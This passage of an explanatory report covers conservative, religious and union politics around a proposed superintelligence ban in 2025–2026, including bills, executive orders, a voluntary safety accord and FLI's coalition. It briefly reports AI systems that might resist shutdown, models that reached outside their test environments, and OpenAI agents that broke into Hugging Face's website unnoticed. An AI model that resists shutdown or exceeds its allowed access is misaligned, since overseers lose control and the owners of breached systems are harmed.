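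This power could in principle be used against a superintelligence, but many researchers worry that a sufficiently capable system would resist or evade a shutdown. The kill switch would then fail when people most needed it. Moran was not trying to prevent such systems. He said of AI, "it's going to keep advancing, and it should", or words very close to that, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

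Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wanted more federal safety rules than most of his party, wrote a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish frameworks covering whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". In exchange, states could not enforce laws on AI development for three years, which revived the 2025 dispute in a milder form. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states urged Congress to drop the restriction on state laws from an early draft. A Massachusetts Democrat and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore.

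Other Republicans proposed narrower measures. Pat Harrigan of North Carolina co-led a bill to help the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards, track how far AI systems are building their successors. Many researchers think this process could lead to superintelligence, and Harrigan said in a release from the Office of Rep. Whitesides that the country needed to understand it "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". Mike Lawler of New York wanted NIST to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them. The law firm Steptoe's tracker lists other bills with Republican sponsors on matters unrelated to superintelligence, such as AI scams.

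The party's leaders were more reluctant. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that companies could police themselves and that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because America would lose its edge over China. Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted that it would progress soon. Tillis, who was retiring, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to put some of them into law later. Roll Call reported that Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week, despite the many warnings in the news.

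The table sorts these politicians by what they endorsed. Hawley appears twice because his speech and his bill asked for different things.

| Kind of measure | Republican and office | Date | What they endorsed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Former members of Congress, not named by FLI | October 2025 | FLI's conditional prohibition | Future of Life Institute |
| Federal testing | Josh Hawley, senator, Missouri | September 2025 | Compulsory evaluation of advanced models, without an approval step | U.S. Senate |
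| Federal shutdown power | Nathaniel Moran, representative, Texas | July 2026 | A kill switch that the government can order a company to use | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
| Federal disclosure | Jay Obernolte, representative, California | September 2026 | Published safety frameworks, with a three-year limit on state laws | Roll Call |
| Federal monitoring | Pat Harrigan, representative, North Carolina | 2026 | Tracking of AI that improves AI | Office of Rep. Whitesides |
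| Voluntary standards | Mike Lawler, representative, New York | September 2026 | Guidelines for AI agents | Common Dreams |
| Children and workers | Josh Hawley, senator, Missouri | September 2025 | Jobs reserved for humans, protection from harmful chatbots | Hawley |
| Children and families | Ron DeSantis, governor, Florida | March 2026 | Counsellor training and a form for reporting harm | Hardin |
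| Criminal liability | James Uthmeier, attorney general, Florida | September 2026 | Prosecution of companies whose AI helps criminals | FOX 35 Orlando |
| State powers | Marjorie Taylor Greene, representative, Georgia | June 2025 | Opposition to the ten-year moratorium, after voting for the package | Woolf |
| State powers | Sarah Huckabee Sanders, governor, Arkansas, with 16 other governors | June 2025 | Removal of the moratorium, support for AI dominance | Woolf |
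| State powers | Angela Paxton, state senator, Texas | Mid-2025 | Removal of the moratorium, light regulation with protection for children | Woolf |
| State powers | Marsha Blackburn, senator, Tennessee | July 2025 | Removal of the moratorium, after negotiating a five-year version | Woolf |
| State powers | Louis Blessing, state senator, Ohio | June 2026 | Opposition to the three-year limit | Office of State Sen. Michael Moore |
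| No federal slowdown | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | September 2026 | Self-regulation by companies | Roll Call |

### Hawley's moratorium on data centres

Hawley's latest demand, for a national moratorium on data centres, fits none of these categories. This kind of moratorium temporarily stops the construction, approval or expansion of the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported the demand. In November 2026, after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act on AI while they still had a majority. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York, had already proposed a data-centre moratorium in the House.

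Hawley had taken a milder approach to the same problem in February, when he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make data centres supply their own power, so that households would not pay for it through higher electricity bills. Opponents of data centres also complain of noise, pollution and secret deals with local officials.

Hawley's moratorium on building data centres would slow the whole AI industry, including work on the medical tools that Johnnie Moore and other supporters of FLI's statement want more of. But it would leave existing data centres running, and a company could use them to train a superintelligence if they were large enough. The moratorium is therefore broader than a ban on superintelligence but less certain to prevent it. It also depends on neighbours' complaints, most of which companies could resolve by building quiet, clean data centres with their own power stations,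 while still trying to build superintelligence.

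## How did the White House and pro-industry conservatives answer?

The Trump administration had committed to developing AI quickly well before FLI released its statement. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan treated winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Hardly anyone in Washington was then proposing a ban on superintelligence, so conservatives who backed this policy were mostly arguing against ordinary regulation, and some of their arguments work less well against a ban.

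### The conservative case for building

The simplest argument is about national strength. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), Trump wrote that leadership in AI would bring America security and "dominance across many domains". He said the country was in a race with its adversaries and that its companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. On this view, a ban would stop America from developing superintelligence while its adversaries continued.

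David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that regulation helps the companies that already lead the market. In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark of Anthropic called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend the rules to its own advantage. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge and cited Vice-President Vance to support his position (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

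Sacks has a point about paperwork, since a large company can afford compliance lawyers and a start-up often cannot. But a prohibition on superintelligence would stop Anthropic too. An incumbent might gain a little if the law froze the market while its models were ahead, but it would lose the product that many of its investors are paying for. The accusation of commercial self-interest also doesn't fit Bannon, Beck or a Franciscan friar, none of whom has an AI company to protect.

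Shortly before FLI's statement came out, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, dismissed talk of "existential risk", as Transformer noted. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he spoke approvingly of Vance's attempt to move the world's conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also said there that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, according to MeriTalk, and he rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

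Together these two principles would rule out a ban almost by definition. A medicines regulator can judge an AI system that reads X-rays, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model while a company is still training it. A ban that covered China would also need the kind of international agreement that Kratsios did not want.

Other conservatives see regulation as helping the left. Trump complained in his December order that states were forcing companies to "embed ideological bias within models". He cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he thought might make AI systems give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently. Miller, by contrast, had expected the companies themselves to teach children left-wing values, which leaves conservatives who distrust both regulators and developers with no obvious side to take.

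James Pethokoukis, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, defended technology as an American tradition. *Luddite's lament* (Pethokoukis, 2025) answered Hawley's NatCon speech by quoting his remarks from 2019, when he complained that American innovation had declined from the Moon landing to smartphones and wished for cures, better transport and voyages to the stars. Pethokoukis replied that the industry had since restored America's ability to send people into space, developed a pandemic vaccine and built AI models that might help with everything on Hawley's list. Yet Hawley was now warning of a caste system in which "genetically modified perfect humans" ruled over imperfect ones.

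This is a good answer to someone who thinks Silicon Valley makes only toys, but a weaker one to FLI's statement, whose preamble also hoped for cures. Supporters of a ban think companies can make most of these advances with narrower tools, and people developed the vaccine and the rockets without superintelligence. Pethokoukis would need to show that the cures depend on superintelligence.

### Sankar and Miller at NatCon

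Shyam Sankar of Palantir made the patriotic case at NatCon. His company sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. He likened technology founders to the Founding Fathers on a panel called "The Need for Heroism", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025).

In his reply, Miller described AI developers as "by and large, globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". He said they wanted mass unemployment, planned communism based on handouts, and saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

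This description was unfair to Sankar. In a conversation at the Hudson Institute, the scholar Walter Russell Mead recalled that technology companies of the 1990s and 2000s had thought of themselves as companies of the world, and Sankar called this a delusion. Palantir's business also depends on its closeness to the American state. But Miller had said "by and large", and his argument did not depend on every executive being a globalist. If nobody can control a superintelligence, its maker's patriotism won't help. Sankar's case for heroic founders assumes that they will stay in control of what they build.

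One reporter wrote that nobody at the conference seemed to agree with Sankar by the end. But at least one pro-industry speaker there expressed concern about AI. According to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told another panel that the future he hoped for was fragile and that "a tiny error could send us down a deeply wrong path".

### If America stops, will China build it?

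Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who had fought for the state-law moratorium, stood beside Trump as the president signed the December order. "It's a race," Cruz said, and if China won it, "the values of that country will affect all of AI". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he mentioned surveillance as one of those values. Trump said at the same ceremony that there was "only going to be one winner here", probably the United States or China, according to LatestLY.

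Both men were defending an order about state laws, but their argument extends easily to superintelligence: somebody will build it, and whoever does so first will gain a lasting advantage. China will continue whatever America does, and a world under Chinese AI would be worse than one under American AI, so America should get there first.

The argument is strongest against a ban that America adopts alone. FLI's statement does not specify who would have to stop, so its supporters can answer that they want every country to stop. They then face Ball's objection to the global body that would have to enforce a worldwide ban. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, which Miller attacked, that the winner will be able to control the machine.

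At NatCon, he described a race towards a cliff in which the superintelligence would become a third player and win every later contest, even if Americans had built it. He thought Xi Jinping could perhaps be persuaded that the Chinese Communist Party would lose all its power to a machine "emperor". He argued that once both governments understood this, they could easily agree to stop, and neither would be tempted to cheat.

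Miller gave no numbers, but a table makes the disagreement clearer. In each pair, the first number is America's payoff and the second is China's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Who builds superintelligence | If the winner controls it | If it ruins everyone, as Miller believes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| America alone | 5, −5 | −10, −10 |
| China alone | −5, 5 | −10, −10 |
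| Both | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the middle column, America does better by building, whether or not China does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if China stops, and −1 instead of −5 if China builds. China faces the same choice, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why someone who accepts these payoffs does not trust treaties.

In Miller's column, a country that broke an agreement to stop would ruin itself, so he is right that neither would be tempted to cheat. But he did not mention that his game has a second stable outcome, in which both countries build. If America is certain that China will build, its payoff is −10 whether or not it builds too, so it has no selfish reason to hold back. Both countries do best if both stop, but each has to believe that the other will.

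The difficulty grows if ruin is likely but not certain. Suppose a superintelligence ruins everyone with probability *p* and otherwise obeys its owner. Let *W* be a country's gain from owning an obedient one, *C* the harm it suffers if its rival owns one, and *L* the loss from ruin.

- If China has definitely stopped, America can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pL* from building, and zero from stopping. It should stop if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If ruin is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is one half, and Miller puts the risk well above that. If ruin is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%.
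- If China is building and each country has an even chance of finishing first, America improves its prospects by (1 − *p*)(*W* + *C*)/2 if it builds too. That is a gain unless ruin is certain, although the gain could disappear if racing made both sides careless and so raised *p*.

A government that takes the danger seriously should therefore stop if it is confident that its rival has stopped, but may well race if it isn't sure. This is why a ban needs a way to detect cheating, which Miller's talk treated as almost unnecessary. Inspectors could watch large data centres and count the chips, but they would find it harder to tell what a company was running on them. They would also need a definition of superintelligence that both countries accepted. Each country gains from developing AI to just short of the point where it becomes catastrophic, and nobody knows exactly where that point is.

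Miller's argument also requires both governments to believe that building superintelligence is ruinous, and each to know that the other believes it. Miller offered no evidence about what Chinese leaders think, and Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax in September 2026, a year after Miller's talk. Even if the game describes the world correctly, the governments will act on their own beliefs, which may be different.

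At NatCon, Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, gave a reply that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. He summed up the government's reasons for speed as "We must beat China and grow the economy", and said they offered families "a barren life". He said that to win, Americans would have to "part ways with everything", including a happier future for their children and grandchildren.

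In the terms used above, Miller argues that *p* is high and Toscano that *W* is low, and either claim makes stopping more attractive. But Toscano's claim doesn't change *C*, because a parent who expects little from an American victory may still dread a Chinese one. Toscano also did not ask America to leave the race. WORLD reported that he borrowed an idea from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described how societies defend themselves when markets start to treat people as instruments. Toscano wanted the administration to bring both sides into government to negotiate.

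A third kind of reply is Bannon's plan to cut China off from chips and American technology, which would slow China without Beijing's consent. If it worked well enough, America could stop pursuing superintelligence without falling behind. It would also make a treaty harder to reach, since China would have little reason to admit American inspectors while it was cut off.

### The industry's political committees

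In August 2025, about a week before NatCon, several technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network built around super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, also supported it.

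The organisers wanted one national framework for AI instead of different laws in each state. They planned to support candidates of either party who agreed and to oppose those who would slow the industry down, much as the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024. Meta set up its own committee for California in the same month, and another in September for state elections elsewhere. But the industry was divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

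Leading the Future was founded to fight regulation, before FLI published its statement. But the group's backers would clearly have reason to oppose a candidate who wanted to outlaw superintelligence.

The companies also had direct access to the president. On the day Hawley spoke at NatCon, about two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump at the White House, where Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked him for being "pro-business, pro-innovation" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat beside him, according to WORLD. Trump had ordered his officials to remove barriers to AI in January 2025, months before the committees existed, and none of this shows that money or flattery produced the policy.

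### Preemption without Congress

The Senate had voted in July 2025 to strip the state-law moratorium from Trump's budget package. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. Trump did not wait for them. His December order used the powers of federal agencies instead:

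- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers.

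Trump also told his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and governments' own use of AI. These exemptions would have met some of the objections that Republicans such as Paxton had raised, but they did not cover state rules on the safety of the most advanced models.

At the signing, Trump said that developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The order did not create one, so a company that escaped state rules would not have had to seek federal approval instead.

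A year later the administration's efforts had not produced a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the order, a White House legislative framework of March 2026 and a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued at each step that neither a president nor an agency can abolish state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, so they evidently weren't deterred.

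Colorado may be an exception. In May 2026 its governor, Democrat Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for the law that Trump singled out, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Butler's group complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the legislature changed the law before any court ruled, so the change does not prove that Trump's legal theory works.

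The bill by Obernolte and Trahan is the most likely route to a federal law, and it has been moving away from what Trump wanted. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November 2026 Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Her version has better prospects because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

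### Sacks's departure and the argument over vetting

In March 2026 Sacks announced he was stepping away from his White House role. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) summed up the administration's policy until then as "let them cook". By May, according to the same article, Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were reportedly pressing for guardrails.

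That spring's argument was about whether the government should examine powerful models before companies release them. Trump called off an order on the subject in May, the month of Bannon's letter, and signed a more modest one on 2 June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aims of a later directive as advancing innovation, strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping America in the lead.

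Officials backed the June order with a framework for reviewing frontier models, but company participation was voluntary and the text was confidential. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised his efforts to advance AI safely, but objected to a secret process that gave the government priority access to new systems. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what officials tested for, or what they would do if a model failed.

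The dates fit the view that the populists brought about this change, but nobody has shown that Bannon's letter persuaded Wiles and Bessent, who are not populist broadcasters, or that the populists drove Sacks out. The Institute for Family Studies did write in May that an AI safety movement within MAGA was in danger of overtaking the pro-technology faction in the White House. But the letter's main demand, compulsory approval, failed. The government also had its own reason to want secure models, because in May the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

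### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a White House summit with technology executives, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future.

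The two-page accord has four layers. Companies should monitor their most advanced models during training and use, checking what the models can do and whether they are aligned. They should look for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, should check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should then receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

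The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves, though the text says that making the measures law may one day make sense. He had not changed his mind about regulation, but he had signed a document that treats misaligned models as a practical problem. The most likely immediate cause is a series of accidents. Mascellino connected the passage about unintended access with recent admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments.

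The original accord had no dates, but Trump's AI task force agreed some with the companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Kratsios, who had once dismissed existential risk, attended the meeting, and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

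These commitments could make accidents less likely, but they are very different from what FLI's signatories wanted. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model that its auditor considers dangerous, so a company could comply in full while building a superintelligence as fast as it can. The public also has no say.

### What the administration means by "Super Intelligence"

Trump's naming order, issued the same day as the accord, gave "Super Intelligence", or SI, the existing legal definition of AI. Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. It would probably include an email spam filter. Despite its title, then, the accord is not about superintelligence in the sense used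 by FLI, Bannon or the Vatican.

Trump chose the name after it beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes in a poll on his Truth Social account, according to Stanciuc. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Kratsios also had to consider whether the new definition he was drafting should replace the one in the statute. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, it could change which systems a law covers without any other change to the text.

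Usage is still mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that had reached or nearly reached the "high bar" of superintelligence. Trump has called people who use the old term "the enemy", but on 4 December he acknowledged that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

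The two meanings are easy to confuse. An official can truthfully say the leading companies have signed a safety accord on Super Intelligence, and a listener may wrongly conclude they have agreed to limits on building machines that outperform everyone. A voter can also like the government's Super Intelligence competition for schoolchildren without approving of superintelligence. Anyone who drafts a ban now has to define the word in the bill.

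## Who brought conservatives, churches, unions and AI safety groups together?

Two AI safety nonprofits did most of the organising. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited conservatives, clergy, union leaders and progressives to the same meetings and supplied the wording on superintelligence that they endorsed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started Humans First, the group behind the letter that Bannon and other Trump allies sent in May 2026. Supporters of the AI industry called the movement a front for left-wing billionaires. They were right that outside money built some of the organisations, but many of the conservatives had been attacking AI for years before anyone organised them.

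### FLI's first contacts on the right

FLI was working with evangelical leaders by May 2025, when its representatives sent journalists the Christian letter to Trump. Perrigo saw the letter as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. Its organisers had political connections that few AI researchers could match. Johnnie Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. Moore had also founded a public relations firm and hardly needed FLI's help to find reporters, so the two sides were probably already working together. Nobody seems to have said publicly who proposed the letter.

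It is even less clear how FLI recruited Bannon and Beck for the October statement. FLI invited the first signatories privately, and no one involved appears to have described how either broadcaster was approached. Some likely routes can only be guessed at. Moore already knew FLI, Benanti had drafted the September appeal in Rome with Bengio and Hinton, and Joe Allen of *War Room* could have asked Bannon.

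By January 2026 FLI employed people to build alliances. William Jones, who later urged the Pope to help create a taboo against superintelligence, led its religious work. Brian Boyd, a moral theologian, was its liaison with American religious groups, and Wes McEnany was its liaison with unions. Jones's biography on FLI's conference page, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), described religious communities as "influential avenues for change" that could help build bipartisan momentum. That explains why a campaign would want churches' support, but the churches may have had their own reasons for giving it.

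### The meeting in New Orleans

In January 2026 FLI gathered about 90 people at a Marriott in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that no one knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Max Tegmark of FLI had sent the invitations, and had already tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan, which Allen also attended. The guests met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Nguyen dated the conference to early January, but FLI's page gives 26 to 28 January.

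Nguyen wrote that the guest list was private, but FLI's page names about 100 people, including a dozen of its own staff and several from the firm that ran the event. Many of the others worked for progressive or civil liberties groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, Common Cause and the Progressive Democrats of America. AI safety groups also sent people, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The religious guests included a rabbi, an assistant pastor and the official who leads AI governance for the Latter-day Saints.

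Only a few of the people named came from recognisably conservative institutions. They included Allen, two staff members of the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative research institute, and an editor of the journal *American Affairs*. The page does not list Bannon, Beck, Moore or Walter Kim, who all later endorsed the result. Some guests may have asked FLI to leave them out, but if the page is roughly complete, conservatives were a small minority at the meeting, though they later supplied many of the best-known endorsers.

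FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other conferences through their size and money. This was a big change from FLI's 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles for AI research that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, said that former colleagues now ran large companies that were racing one another to build AGI.

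Marianna Richardson, who handles communications for the G20 Interfaith Forum, described the discussions in *Keep the Future Human*. She wrote that Aguirre opened by accusing the companies of a "race to replace" people and asked the guests to agree on a declaration before they left. The guests discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth, erode human dignity and take away privacy. Some compared the largest platforms to feudal manors, much as Bannon had when he warned of techno-feudalism. The guests wanted help from religious communities, which people already trust, but noted that many of those communities felt unprepared for AI.

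The guests agreed faster than Allen had expected. Even the declaration's least popular principle had 94% approval. FLI had chosen whom to invite, so the figure is weak evidence of what other conservatives or trade unionists would accept. But it shows that the progressives in the room, who greatly outnumbered the conservatives on FLI's published list, were willing to support a conditional ban on superintelligence.

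### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. It contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, individual liberty and corporate accountability. Hardin (2026) said in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting. FLI wrote the preamble.

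*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the October statement's prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word, with the same two conditions, under the heading of human control. Another principle under that heading would forbid anyone to design AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This rule has no condition for lifting it, and many researchers expect a superintelligence to come from AI that improves itself. A company could therefore satisfy both conditions of the October statement and still be barred from the most likely way of building superintelligence.

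Most of the other principles concern AI that people already use. The signatories wanted companies to label AI-generated content, test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, and stop building products that make children emotionally dependent. They wanted criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children. They also opposed legal personhood for AI. Beck had proposed a constitutional amendment to outlaw it two months earlier.

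The endorsers included the teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders. Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim signed as individuals, as did Susan Rice, Ralph Nader, Bengio and Stuart Russell. The declaration's website now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran AI at Microsoft, is among the four names displayed most prominently there, so FLI evidently stopped excluding the industry after New Orleans.

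A signature under 33 principles is weak evidence that the signatory cares about any particular one. FLI at first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had signed, but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute said only that it supported "the spirit" of the principles, and it published its own statement alongside them. There it called for stronger collective bargaining, retraining and copyright protection, and warned against assuming that the spread of AI is inevitable, but did not mention superintelligence. A union official could sincerely endorse the declaration for its rules on work and children without having thought about the ban.

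### Money, expertise, audiences and members

Weingarten told Nguyen that her teachers' union wanted unlikely allies because it could put only limited pressure on legislators over child safety by itself. Legislators would start to worry, she said, if the teachers joined with other unions, religious groups and some people on the right. She called this a "demanding coalition", in which political opponents pursue one demand together.

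FLI paid for much of the publicity. In February it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, it cannot campaign for candidates. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), FLI had also funded 30 projects by people making online videos and other media about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. Fortune (2026) reported that FLI was the largest single funder of Pause AI, an international protest group founded in the Netherlands.

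The table shows what each partner added.

| Partner | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| FLI | Meetings, draft texts, advertising money and staff for outreach |
| Bengio, Russell and other researchers | Scientific authority |
| Bannon and Beck | Large conservative audiences |
| Moore, Rodriguez and Kim | Contacts with Trump's circle and with evangelical churches |
| Teachers' and actors' unions | Organised members whom legislators notice |
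| Parents of children harmed by chatbots | Personal testimony |
| Ekō, an online campaign group with about 23 million members | A mass petition |
| CAIS | A loan and staff to start Humans First |
| Humans First | Town halls, protests and letters from Trump's allies |

Ekō ran its petition because the declaration's organisers asked for help building "the largest public campaign on AI in history", according to Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026). The petition names Musk and Altman as billionaires racing to conquer AI and omits the technical arguments. The partners did not need to agree on why AI was dangerous. The Inquirer noted that the AI safety movement's new allies did not necessarily share its worst fears.

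### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

FLI held its largest public event, the Pro-Human Assembly, in Washington on 15 September 2026. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of several hundred attendees. The weekend before, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had promised in an essay to slow the company's most advanced work, and Altman and Musk had quickly endorsed it. Amodei's reasons included a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of the AI company Hugging Face without anyone noticing.

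The announced speakers came from nearly every part of the alliance. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) listed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, along with Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Greg Casar, Weingarten, Kim and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Parents whose children had killed themselves described the children's conversations with chatbots, and the actress Ashley Judd discussed AI's bias against women.

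Sanders called AI regulation "as American as apple pie". He welcomed the companies' promises to slow down but said that a driver heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Miller had used the same cliff image at NatCon a year earlier. Bannon said that both men were trying to rise above partisanship, according to Shepard and Birnbaum. Their speeches were most alike in their attacks on the power of technology billionaires. Curi noted that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be.

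Sanders and Bannon disagreed most about China, since Sanders's treaty would require some cooperation with Beijing and Bannon's quarantine would end much of the cooperation that already exists. They could share a stage because FLI did not ask either to endorse the other's plan.

Some speakers also wanted different things from the coming elections. Weingarten told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would make safety as important as innovation, and that this would help turn the election. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, wanted both parties to treat the subject as central. She also warned Congress against offering parents a good law on children's online safety in exchange for a bad one on AI. The day after the event, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI. Stan reported no similar announcement from a Republican.

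### How Humans First began

Humans First is the best-documented case of an AI safety group helping to create a conservative one. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account. Transformer has financial ties to two of the organisations involved. It discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has also given CAIS millions of dollars, and its publisher has received money from FLI. The account is more credible because it includes details that CAIS would probably rather not advertise, such as the unpaid loan.

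Allen had worked as a concert rigger before he became a technology writer. By May 2025 he was summing up his beliefs about AI as "Humans First" and thinking about how to unite *War Room*'s audience with disaffected liberals. He did not expect AI to destroy humanity and thought the researchers who did were exaggerating, but he found their warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. In 2025 he met Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, and Oliver Zhang, its managing director. According to Allen, their talks about creating Humans First began that summer.

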